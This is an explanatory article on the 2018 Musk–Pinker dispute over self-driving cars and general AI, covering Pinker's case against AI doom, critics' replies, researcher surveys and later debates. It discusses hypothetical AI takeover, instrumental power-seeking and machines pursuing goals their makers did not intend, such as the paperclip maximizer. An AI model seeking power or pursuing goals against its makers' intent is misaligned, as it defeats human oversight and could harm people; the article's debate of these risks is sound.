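# Elon Musk and Steven Pinker on self-driving cars and the risk from general AI

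## What Pinker and Musk said in 2018

In February 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the entrepreneur Elon Musk disagreed in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Pinker said on a podcast that Musk could not be serious about the danger, since Musk's own company was building self-driving cars. Musk answered on Twitter that Pinker had confused the software in a car, which does one job, with a future AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Behind the exchange was a broader dispute about whether such an AI would differ in kind from existing software, and whether anyone has good reason to expect harm from it. That dispute began before 2018 and has continued since.

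### The two men in February 2018

Pinker is a cognitive scientist and psychology professor at Harvard. He became known for books on language and the mind, including *The Language Instinct* and *How the Mind Works*, and later wrote a long history of the decline of violence. *Enlightenment Now*, published on 13 February 2018, defends reason, science and humanism as the sources of human progress. Bill Gates had already called it his new favorite book of all time. Part of it argues against the fear that AI will bring catastrophe. Pinker gave the podcast interview to discuss the book.

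Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had been warning about AI for more than three years. On 2 August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, to his Twitter followers and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Metz (2018) recounts in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. On 24 October of that year he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat people faced, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). An existential threat, or existential risk, is one that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Newspapers picked up his line from the same event, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", which Kedmey (2014) quotes in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence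 is like 'summoning the demon'*.

In July 2017 Musk warned a meeting of US state governors about AI and asked for regulation before it was too late. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, reports that he set AI apart from car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs because only AI put civilization in danger. So Musk had separated the harm that cars do from the harm he feared from AI well before Pinker brought up cars. His main example was an AI on the internet that starts a war with fake news and spoofed email accounts. But The Sociable's *AI is so ethereal that people don't understand its 'existential risk'* (2017) also quotes him telling the governors that people would not know how to react to AI until they "see robots going down the street killing people". That remark is rather close to the picture Pinker would make fun of.

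Accounts of Musk's views also often cite a January 2015 open letter that he signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It is weaker evidence of his views than the speeches. The letter calls for research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do", mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, and counts autonomous vehicles among the field's successes. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, also signed it. Two months earlier, he had sat with Facebook colleagues at a dinner where they tried to talk Musk out of his fears.

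Musk had also co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research lab, in 2015. On 20 February 2018, a week before the tweet, OpenAI (2018) announced that he would leave its board. The only reason it gave was that Tesla was becoming "more focused on AI" and his departure would remove a possible future conflict. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, linked the conflict specifically to Tesla's autonomous driving technology.

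In February 2018 the public had only the explanation about Tesla for Musk's departure. A different account came out in court eight years later, after Musk had sued OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified that the founders had not wanted any single person to control general AI (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had tried to merge the lab with Tesla and that the other founders had refused (Michigan Public, 2026). Both men were speaking for the side that Musk was suing. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but that verdict does not establish why he left, and he could well have had both a quarrel over control and a real conflict of interest.

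### Narrow AI, general AI, compute and utility functions

Musk packed four technical terms into his tweet, and a car's driving software can illustrate all of them.

Driving software is narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task. It uses readings from cameras and other sensors to control steering, braking and acceleration. It cannot draft a contract or plan a burglary, however good it becomes at driving. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016, is also narrow AI.

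General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do, such as driving, handling contracts, doing chemistry, persuading people and designing better AI. Nobody had such a system in 2018. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Musk wrote "general AI" in the tweet but spoke of superintelligence in most of his warnings, and he did not distinguish carefully between the two.

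Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and for a self-driving car these are separate amounts. Computers in a data center train the software by adjusting it repeatedly on a huge stock of recorded driving. A chip in the car then runs the software, doing far less calculation in total but repeating it many times a second while the car is moving.

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, so that a system can choose the action with the highest expected score. To get the expected score of an action, the system multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

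expected score of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × score of the outcome)

Suppose a parked van blocks the lane. The car can wait, which takes half a minute and scores −1 for certain. Or it can pull out into the other lane, which scores 0 without a collision and −10,000 with one. If the collision risk is one in a thousand, pulling out has an expected score of 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −10, so the car waits. If the risk is one in a million, the expected score is −0.01, so the car pulls out. The numbers are invented and real driving software is much more complicated, but the example shows how much depends on what the scoring rule covers. This rule covers a single trip, so nothing is scored after the car parks.

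Musk did not define an "open-ended" utility function, but the phrase most naturally means a scoring rule that takes in the world at large and has no point at which the job is done. Two weeks after the tweet, at the South by Southwest festival (SXSW) in Austin, he gave the example of a utility function that tells an AI to maximize human happiness (PJ Media, 2018). Happiness can always be increased, and almost anything in the world might affect it. Musk worried about the method a superintelligent AI might use to maximize it.

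### The podcast and the tweet

Pinker made his remarks on episode 296 of *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, a podcast from the magazine *Wired*. If Musk were really serious about the threat, Pinker said, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars", which he described as "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see". Later in the episode he accused Musk of hypocrisy for warning about AI while being "the world's most energetic purveyor of it". Schilling (2018), in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, quotes both passages. She adds that Pinker compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, the prediction that computers which stored years as two digits would fail all over the world on 1 January 2000. Very little failed. (Programmers had also spent years on repairs beforehand, so people who want precautions against AI can use the same example.)

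Pinker also joked that Musk loses no sleep over the thought of a Tesla that would "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks" and run over whoever was in the way. Morris (2018) quotes the line in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat*. A car designed only to arrive quickly might cut across a park, but nobody expects a Tesla to do so, because no engineer would build a car with only that aim. If ordinary engineering prevents this problem in cars, Pinker's listeners could ask why it should fail in more capable machines.

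Unlike that argument, Pinker's charge of hypocrisy concerns Musk rather than AI. It could be entirely correct without AI being any safer, since people sometimes profit from things they rightly call dangerous. Metz later reported an episode that fits the charge. A few weeks after the 2014 dinner at which Musk told Facebook's leaders that AI was dangerous, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving project. Whether Musk's warnings conflict with his work on self-driving cars depends on how much those cars have to do with general AI.

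Musk replied on 27 February that "humanity is in deep trouble" if even Pinker did not understand how "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" differs from general AI, which he said "*literally* has a million times more compute power" and "an open-ended utility function". He had dismissed a critic in much the same tone before. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible" and said that panic about AI could hold back benefits such as self-driving cars. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited", as Metz relates.

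The tweet to Pinker has more content than that. It makes one claim about compute and another about goals.

Musk said that general AI has a million times more compute than a car. He gave no source for the figure and did not say whether he meant compute for training the AI or for running it. General AI did not exist in 2018, so the figure must be either an estimate of how much compute it would need or a forecast of how much its builders would give it.

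Musk also says that general AI has an open-ended utility function, while a car's software only has to drive. This claim does not follow from his claim about compute. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather does far more calculation than a car, but it only has to produce a forecast. A programmer could also give a tiny program the goal of maximizing human happiness, but it would accomplish nothing. Musk's warning requires both claims to be true of the same machine, so that it has a goal that extends to the whole world and enough capability to act on it.

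He put the point more fully at SXSW on 11 March. "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk," he said, according to Syrmopoulos in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. He said it would put people out of work and produce better weapons, but only digital superintelligence endangered the species. Yet his evidence for how fast that danger was approaching came from narrow AI. According to Preliasco (2018) in *Our Last Innovation?*, Musk pointed to AlphaGo. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, reached a superhuman level after 70 hours of play against itself and could learn other games by the same method. In Preliasco's account, Musk was frightened that somebody might apply that kind of learning to problems in general. The line between narrow and general AI looks less sharp in this talk than in the tweet.

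### Pinker's answer in April

Most accounts of the quarrel end with Musk's tweet, but Pinker replied to it in an email interview, *Steven Pinker*, which the online magazine Quillette published on 20 April 2018. The interviewers changed Musk's point somewhat when they put it to Pinker. They described general AI as potentially "many millions of times more powerful" than narrow AI, whereas Musk had written of a million times more compute, and they left out the utility function. Pinker wrote about goals despite that omission and ignored the number.

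Pinker began by arguing that general AI did not exist and was "probably an incoherent concept", a "sloppy extrapolation" from the differences between one person and another. He seems to mean that because tests can rank people by intelligence, we are tempted to imagine the same scale continuing past the cleverest human to machines that are better at everything. Pinker denies that there is such a scale and holds that intelligence exists only "relative to goals and the knowledge needed to attain them". Driving takes knowledge of roads and chemistry takes knowledge of molecules, so on this view it makes little sense to speak of a machine that has intelligence in general.

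Pinker also argued that the doomsday stories would fail even if much more powerful systems arrived. He took up the best-known one, Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker wrote that a system that chased one goal and was oblivious to all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and give it power. The first claim is about what the word "intelligence" means, but the second is a prediction about companies and governments, and events could prove it wrong.

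Pinker turned last to stories in which AI systems seize control for themselves. He thought these rest on a fallacy, the idea "that intelligence implies a will to power". Humans have both traits, but only because natural selection happened to produce them together. An engineer who builds an intelligent machine need not give it any wish to dominate.

Pinker did not mention self-driving cars again or repeat the charge of hypocrisy. He also said nothing about compute, including Musk's figure.

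### How the press judged the exchange

By then Morris had already sided with Musk in Fortune on 3 March, calling Pinker's comment "deeply silly on the face of it". He explained that Tesla's Autopilot, AlphaGo and the algorithm behind Facebook's newsfeed each handle one task, while Musk feared systems able to reproduce all human decision making. The fact that Tesla designs its cars not to kill people is therefore weak evidence about what a machine intelligence might someday do. Morris credited Musk with observing that a car has nothing like a mind that could decide to hurt anyone. This was Morris's interpretation, since the tweet mentions compute and a utility function but not a mind. He also allowed that work on Autopilot might contribute to general AI, and he raised the worry that limited AI systems for hacking and social manipulation were only a few years away. Those dangers would come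 from narrow AI, which Musk's tweet was not about.

Morris ended by noting that Pinker was a psychologist and linguist and "not a technologist". But many technologists agreed with Pinker. At an Amazon conference that month, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He said that among AI scientists, the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument". According to Metz, Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, thought both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme.

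Schilling, a professor of management at New York University, had written about the quarrel in Inc. magazine a day before Morris. She spent less effort scolding Pinker and more explaining what Musk meant. She wrote that narrow AI is all around us, setting off the airbag in a crash and stopping the dryer when the clothes are dry. Some of these programs learn to do their task better, but they "do not get to change their objective". This distinction differs slightly from Musk's, because an AI with an open-ended utility function may also be unable to change its objective. The paperclip machine is frightening precisely because it never changes its objective. Schilling agreed with Musk that self-driving cars belong with narrow AI, but only "for now at least".

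## Pinker's case against AI doom in Enlightenment Now

Pinker's jab about self-driving cars came from the book he was promoting. In the chapter "Existential Threats" he writes that several smart people take the danger of AI seriously "(if a bit hypocritically)". His examples are Musk, whose company makes self-driving cars, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who gave his warning through a speech synthesizer. Pinker then argues at length that the fear is misplaced. Most of the argument also appears in *We're told to fear robots*, which Popular Science adapted from the book for its Spring 2018 issue.

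Pinker (2015) had made parts of this case three years earlier in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay for the website Edge. He granted that a machine could "in principle" match and exceed the human mind, since he regards thinking as a kind of computation, but he doubted that anyone would ever have a strong enough economic reason to build one. So he and Musk agreed that such a machine is physically possible, but disagreed about whether people would build it and what it would do.

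### Motives and knowledge

Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal". He argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else, so a system can be very clever without wanting anything in particular. He also argues, as he later did in his reply to Musk, that natural selection gave people their wish to dominate and that engineers can leave it out of a machine. He compares the fear of a power-hungry AI to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles at flying, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. In the Edge essay, he wrote that stories of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

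This is a good answer to the film version of the danger. But if goals are separate from intelligence, an intelligent machine won't necessarily have harmless goals either. It might also seek power only as a means, because power helps with almost any goal. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) says he explained this to Pinker on a panel in Brussels in October 2017, where he distinguished a system's final goals from the instrumental goals it pursues as means. By Häggström's account, Pinker made a claim minutes later that Häggström thought he had already answered. It was probably too late to change the book by then, but Pinker was still using the argument in April 2018.

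Pinker's next argument is about what an AI would be able to do, and he develops it in more detail in the book than in his reply to Musk. He describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each holding knowledge about one sort of problem. Knowledge comes from proposing explanations and testing them against the world, one domain at a time, and running a program faster can't replace the tests. Even a machine that had read the whole internet would have only finite data. He therefore rejects "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself repeatedly and becomes unstoppable almost at once. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, in which an AI designs a faster processor for itself. Somebody still has to manufacture the processor, in a plant that needs a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world and tightly controlled rooms.

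Pinker cited the AI of the 2010s as evidence, describing each system as an "idiot savant". One program, for example, captioned a photograph of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. His description was fair in 2018, but the language models of the 2020s, which write code and prove theorems as well as chat, have made it out of date. He also wrote that he knew of no projects to build general AI, but OpenAI and DeepMind both already aimed to build it. His point about experiments and factories does not depend on either claim.

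Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom Pinker thanks in his preface, assessed these arguments in a mostly admiring review, *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*. He accepts that minds contain many special-purpose parts, but thinks there is also a general problem-solving ability. Newton had more of it than a dullard, who has more of it than a chicken. The width of the birth canal and the food supply of our ancestors limited Newton's brain, and Aaronson finds it hard to believe that Newton came anywhere near the limits set by physics.

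On the factories, he imagines a mammoth that sees the first humans and reasons that they are clever, but it is much bigger and stronger. In the short run the mammoth would be right, because it takes time to turn cleverness into spears. But over tens of thousands of years or more, the arrival of humans was a catastrophe for wild animals. The chip plants are therefore a stronger reason to expect that an AI would need time to gain power than to think it never could.

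### Misread instructions and untested machines

Pinker also addresses a scenario in which an AI that doesn't seek power causes harm by carrying out a harmless goal people give it too literally, like the genie who grants a badly worded wish. In one example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, which Musk used at SXSW a few weeks after the book came out, an AI told to maximize human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

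Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because each depends on two unlikely premises. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". The machine would have to be brilliant enough to rewire brains, yet too dim to understand a simple request. Pinker writes that weighing one goal against another "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and he thinks the same of working out what a speaker means.

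Aaronson saw that this conflicts with what Pinker had said about motives. If intelligence is a set of tools that can serve any goal, then great intelligence could serve a goal that looks insane to us, as it often has in human beings. Even if Pinker defines intelligence to include understanding people, his own account implies that the wish to oblige them has to come from somewhere else. A machine could therefore understand exactly what its makers meant and still do something different.

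Pinker would have to answer that the makers will supply that wish and check that it works, and he does expect this of them. He writes that AI is like any other technology, "developed incrementally, designed to satisfy multiple conditions, tested before it is implemented". In the Edge essay he named food processors, table saws, space heaters and automobiles as products whose designers built in safeguards using common sense, with no new moral philosophy. He thought that fears of runaway AI assume it will arrive before anyone can design precautions, whereas real progress was "hype-defyingly slow" and would leave "humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". He advised against building a computer that was malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof.

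This argument depends on AI developing slowly enough for trial and error and on developers holding back when they see danger. Aaronson doubted that they would hold back, pointing out that people built nuclear weapons for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. A dangerous AI would be harder to contain than a bomb because it would consist of code that anyone could copy, and one would be enough to cause disaster. The comparison with table saws works partly because a bad saw injures one person and the maker can then fix the next model. Pinker assumes that the early failures of advanced AI will be similarly small.

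The premise of slow progress has looked weaker since. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2060 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A 2023 survey put the date at 2047, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

### The costs of false alarms

Elsewhere in the chapter Pinker argues that worrying too much can do serious harm, because "false alarms to catastrophic risks can themselves be catastrophic". Fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. He says the great powers will not promise never to use nuclear weapons first partly because they want to keep them for use against other supposed existential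 threats, such as bioterror and cyberattacks. He says that alarm can also cause fatalism, since people who keep hearing that humanity is doomed may stop working on problems they could solve. He makes the same point about climate change.

These points concern whether and how to give warnings, and leave open whether AI is dangerous. Aaronson, writing about climate change, complained that a view can be useful without being likely to be true, and asked how you make yourself believe in something you understand to be a placebo. Another critic, Émile Torres, objected that Pinker had failed to distinguish between frightening the general public, which may do damage, and having a small group of specialists study the problem, which would not do the same damage. The missile gap and Iraq were also disasters because the alarms were false, so Pinker can put warnings about AI in the same class only if his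 other arguments have shown that those warnings are false too.

### The quarrel over sources

Torres, a scholar of existential risk who then wrote as Phil Torres, published a long critique of the chapter in 2018 and a shorter essay in the online magazine Salon in January 2019. Much of the criticism concerned Pinker's scholarship. Pinker had cited hardly any academic work on existential risk and had relied on newspapers and magazines, including an old Salon article by Torres. He had called people who worry about such risks "pessimists", though many of them, including Musk, are enthusiastic about technology. Torres also said that Pinker had quoted people out of context, including the writer Eric Zencey. Pinker quoted Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking", although Zencey himself believed that an apocalypse was approaching.

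The most serious complaint was that Pinker had listed Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and co-author of the field's standard textbook, among experts who dismiss the threat from AI. Russell was already well known for arguing that the threat was real. When the research group AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, two years before Pinker's book, it showed them an excerpt from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) records.

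Pinker also quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers never talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", only about "building bridges". Pinker uses it to support the view that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. But Russell was warning about the risk, so the more natural reading is that AI researchers should treat safety as part of their job.

Pinker replied that January in an email to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who posted it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He did not dispute that Russell worries about "poorly designed" AI, but pointed out that in the same article Russell also sees "reasons for optimism" and names five ways to control the danger. Pinker took these as reasons why the apocalyptic fears had been ill-conceived from the start. He accused Russell of a "two-step" of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that we must have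 safeguards. He also repeated that nobody would build the paperclip machine, and added: "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." He said he had quoted Zencey and the others for their apt wording and had never claimed that they agreed with him.

That is a reasonable defense of quoting a well-turned sentence, but it doesn't justify listing Russell among experts who dismiss the threat. Putting someone on that list means claiming that they dismiss it, and a person who thinks we can manage a danger by taking certain steps has not dismissed it. In his own email, Pinker calls the two-step "common among AI-fear-sowers", which is inconsistent with listing Russell as unworried.

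Häggström added his criticism the same week. He had loved Pinker's earlier books, but he called this chapter "jam-packed with bad scholarship". His post adds little independent evidence about the chapter. He takes his examples from an earlier book, a 2014 online comment and the Brussels panel, and refers readers to Torres for the rest.

### What AI researchers have told surveys

In the email to Coyne, Pinker also wrote that the threat from AI is "completely hypothetical, and dismissed by most AI researchers". In the book he had said only that most experts in AI "aren't losing sleep" over it. The email's claim is stronger, because a researcher who thinks the danger is real but unlikely may not lose sleep over it but hasn't dismissed it.

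In the 2016 survey, the closest in time to the book, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers about the long-run effect of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that it would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. More of the researchers shared Pinker's doubts about foom, with half thinking it unlikely that AI would set off an explosion of ever faster progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%, and at least 11% of respondents dismissed the threat, since that many were certain that the outcome would be good.

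AI Impacts has repeated its survey with almost the same questions. Its latest large round, in 2024, drew 1,580 respondents, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round asked its 2,778 respondents, in one question, how likely they thought "future AI advances causing human extinction" or some "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than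 bad ones.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey. One worry is that people who already fear AI are more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part, which is not low for a survey of this kind. She also found that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given the social effects of superhuman machines little or very little thought. That is in some tension with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey which found that the experts who know least about AI safety worry least, though the two surveys did not measure the same thing.

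A better reason for caution is that the answers are not very consistent. In 2023 the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116. The forecasts are about 70 years apart, though the two events are nearly the same. Some people may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. The surveys are therefore poor evidence that the chance of extinction is 5%. They are much better evidence about whether most researchers dismiss the threat, and Pinker's email was wrong about that.

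Some newer polls seem to contradict him even more strongly but have less to do with his claim. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late 2025 a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far from extinction.

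AI researchers have also begun to ask for a slower pace. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that more than 1,250 of them signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which warns that society "may need the option to buy time". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. They may have been thinking of lost jobs or cyberattacks, so we can't infer from that figure how many fear extinction.

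## Is general AI different in kind from a self-driving car?

Musk tweeted that general AI has a million times more compute than a car, a figure that can now be compared with the training clusters AI companies have built since.

### A million times more compute

A new Tesla in 2018 carried a cut-down version of Nvidia's Drive PX 2 computer. Nvidia rated the full version at 24 trillion operations a second, so 10 trillion, or 10¹³, is a fair round number for the car. A million times that, Musk's figure for general AI, is 10¹⁹. Nvidia rates its H100 AI chip at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 5,000 of them would reach 10¹⁹. In September 2024 Musk's AI company, xAI, switched on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s. In July 2025 he announced 550,000 newer chips for a second site.

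| Hardware | Peak operations per second | Multiple of the 2018 car |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's onboard computer, 2018 | 10¹³ | 1 |
| Tesla's onboard computer, 2019 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 14 |
| One server with eight H100 chips | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,600 |
| Musk's figure for general AI | 10¹⁹ | 1 million |
| Tesla's training cluster, end of 2024 | 10²⁰ | 10 million |
| Colossus, September 2024 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 20 million |
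| Colossus 2, as announced in July 2025 | about 2.5 × 10²¹ | about 250 million |

These are peak rates for low-precision arithmetic, and real workloads reach only part of them. Even so, Musk's number looks too low by this comparison, because a 2018 Tesla would need about 55,000 years to do what Colossus can do in a day.

But a car runs a trained model, while Colossus trains one. If we compare running with running, the gap shrinks a great deal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a general language model from 2024, fits on a single server with eight H100s. That is 1,600 times the 2018 car and only about 110 times the computer that Tesla began installing a year later. If we compare training with training, the gap almost disappears. By the end of 2024 Tesla had about 50,000 H100s for training its driving software, half as many as Colossus started with. (Chip counts don't show how long each company spent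 on a single model, so the real ratio could be larger.)

So a factor of a million appears only when the compute for training is compared with the compute for driving. Compute is also a poor indicator of what kind of system it will produce. Tesla's cluster had ten times the compute that Musk assigned to general AI, and Tesla used it to make software that drives a car.

Nor does a million times more compute mean a million times more ability, which is roughly how Quillette's interviewers put it to Pinker. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, quotes a rule of thumb from Sam Altman, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Taken literally, with logarithms to base 10, this gives

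log(1,000,000 × resources) = log(resources) + 6

A millionfold increase would then add six steps, each requiring ten times as much compute as the last. Whether six steps are a lot depends on how much each step adds, and Pinker doubts that such a scale exists.

### Pinker and Aaronson on general intelligence

Pinker defended that doubt at length in June 2022. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), a post on Aaronson's blog, contains Pinker's essay, a response and a rejoinder. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, prompted the exchange. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from a vast amount of writing, and researchers were arguing over how capable larger versions would become.

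Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. A basketball strategy that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose. He therefore expected engineers to produce "just better and better gadgets", and asked who cares whether the best driving system would also make a good babysitter.

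Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, but he described a machine that he thought anyone would call superintelligent, a simulation of Albert Einstein running a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also sped-up copies of other great scientists and writers, the original humans would have little left to do but understand and carry out the results. Aaronson concluded that the idea makes sense, so whether anyone can build such a machine is a question for engineers.

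Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's views on quantum physics and his belief that only a world government could save mankind. He also argued that speed is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If the number doubles with each added unit of complexity, a searcher who is a thousand times faster gets only about ten units further, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Faster thinking also wouldn't shorten particle accelerator experiments or clinical trials.

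Aaronson saw a "switcheroo" in the point about search, because his machine already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before he sped it up. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who shared Pinker's doubts, had a better objection, which the blog post *just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) reprints. He argued that a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwin would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers if he were made a thousand times faster. Davis's example shows that speed is not the same as intelligence, but it also implies that Einstein had something the mediocre scientist lacked and extra time could not replace, which Aaronson would call intelligence.

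In a second round that July, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson relayed a question from the writer Sarah Constantin. Pinker has long defended IQ tests and the *g* factor, the statistical finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Constantin asked why he wouldn't extend *g* beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can build a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He thought it senseless to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 or AlphaGo.

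Pinker also compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which he thought anyone would recognize but nobody would ever see. Aaronson pointed out that this was a different claim, because an idea we could recognize in practice is coherent, and the only question left is whether anyone will achieve it. He added that a nineteenth-century skeptic could have laughed at the idea of a single device for playing music, sending letters, keeping a calendar and doing calculations. The skeptic would have been right that such a device was hard to build, but computers now do all of these things.

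### The exchange with Scott Alexander

The argument resumed, less politely, in autumn 2026 between Pinker and a new opponent, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. On 20 September, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, he challenged Pinker to a public debate "anywhere, anytime".

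Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He said that debates reward zingers and that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not an audience's mood. He apologized for any offense and praised Alexander's brilliance, but repeated that most stories of AI doom were "preposterous". He also listed four arguments against them, starting with one he had made before, that intelligence is a mechanism and not a quantity.

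In his reply of 6 October, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just below the human level.

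He then dated Pinker's first doubt to 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and said that at each stage Pinker seemed to find further improvement implausible. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and was plainly better than GPT-2.

The second doubt comes from the 2022 debate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had found that they failed questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it." GPT-4 could do such sums, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations.

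In 2023 Pinker remarked that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." AI has improved exponentially on at least one measure, though it covers only software. The research organization METR tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that this length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. At the first rate the length roughly triples in a year, and at the second it grows about elevenfold.

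Pinker had already answered the second item. Right after stating his doubt in 2022, he wrote that even if larger models avoided the blunders, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". This is a legitimate defense of his theory, but his doubt was a forecast about what the models would do, and it was wrong. Alexander is imprecise about the reason for the doubt. He attributes it to Pinker's view that intelligence is not a meaningful way to look at the problem, but Pinker's own explanation was that huge training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a "world model", an internal picture of how things work. In an earlier post, *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander had argued that people have world models only in the same loose sense that they have utility functions. Their messy habits of thought come close to the ideal when they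 work well.

Alexander also argues that a general factor is not unique to humans. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats, in other primates and across animal species. He says the generations of AI systems that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in those extra skills.

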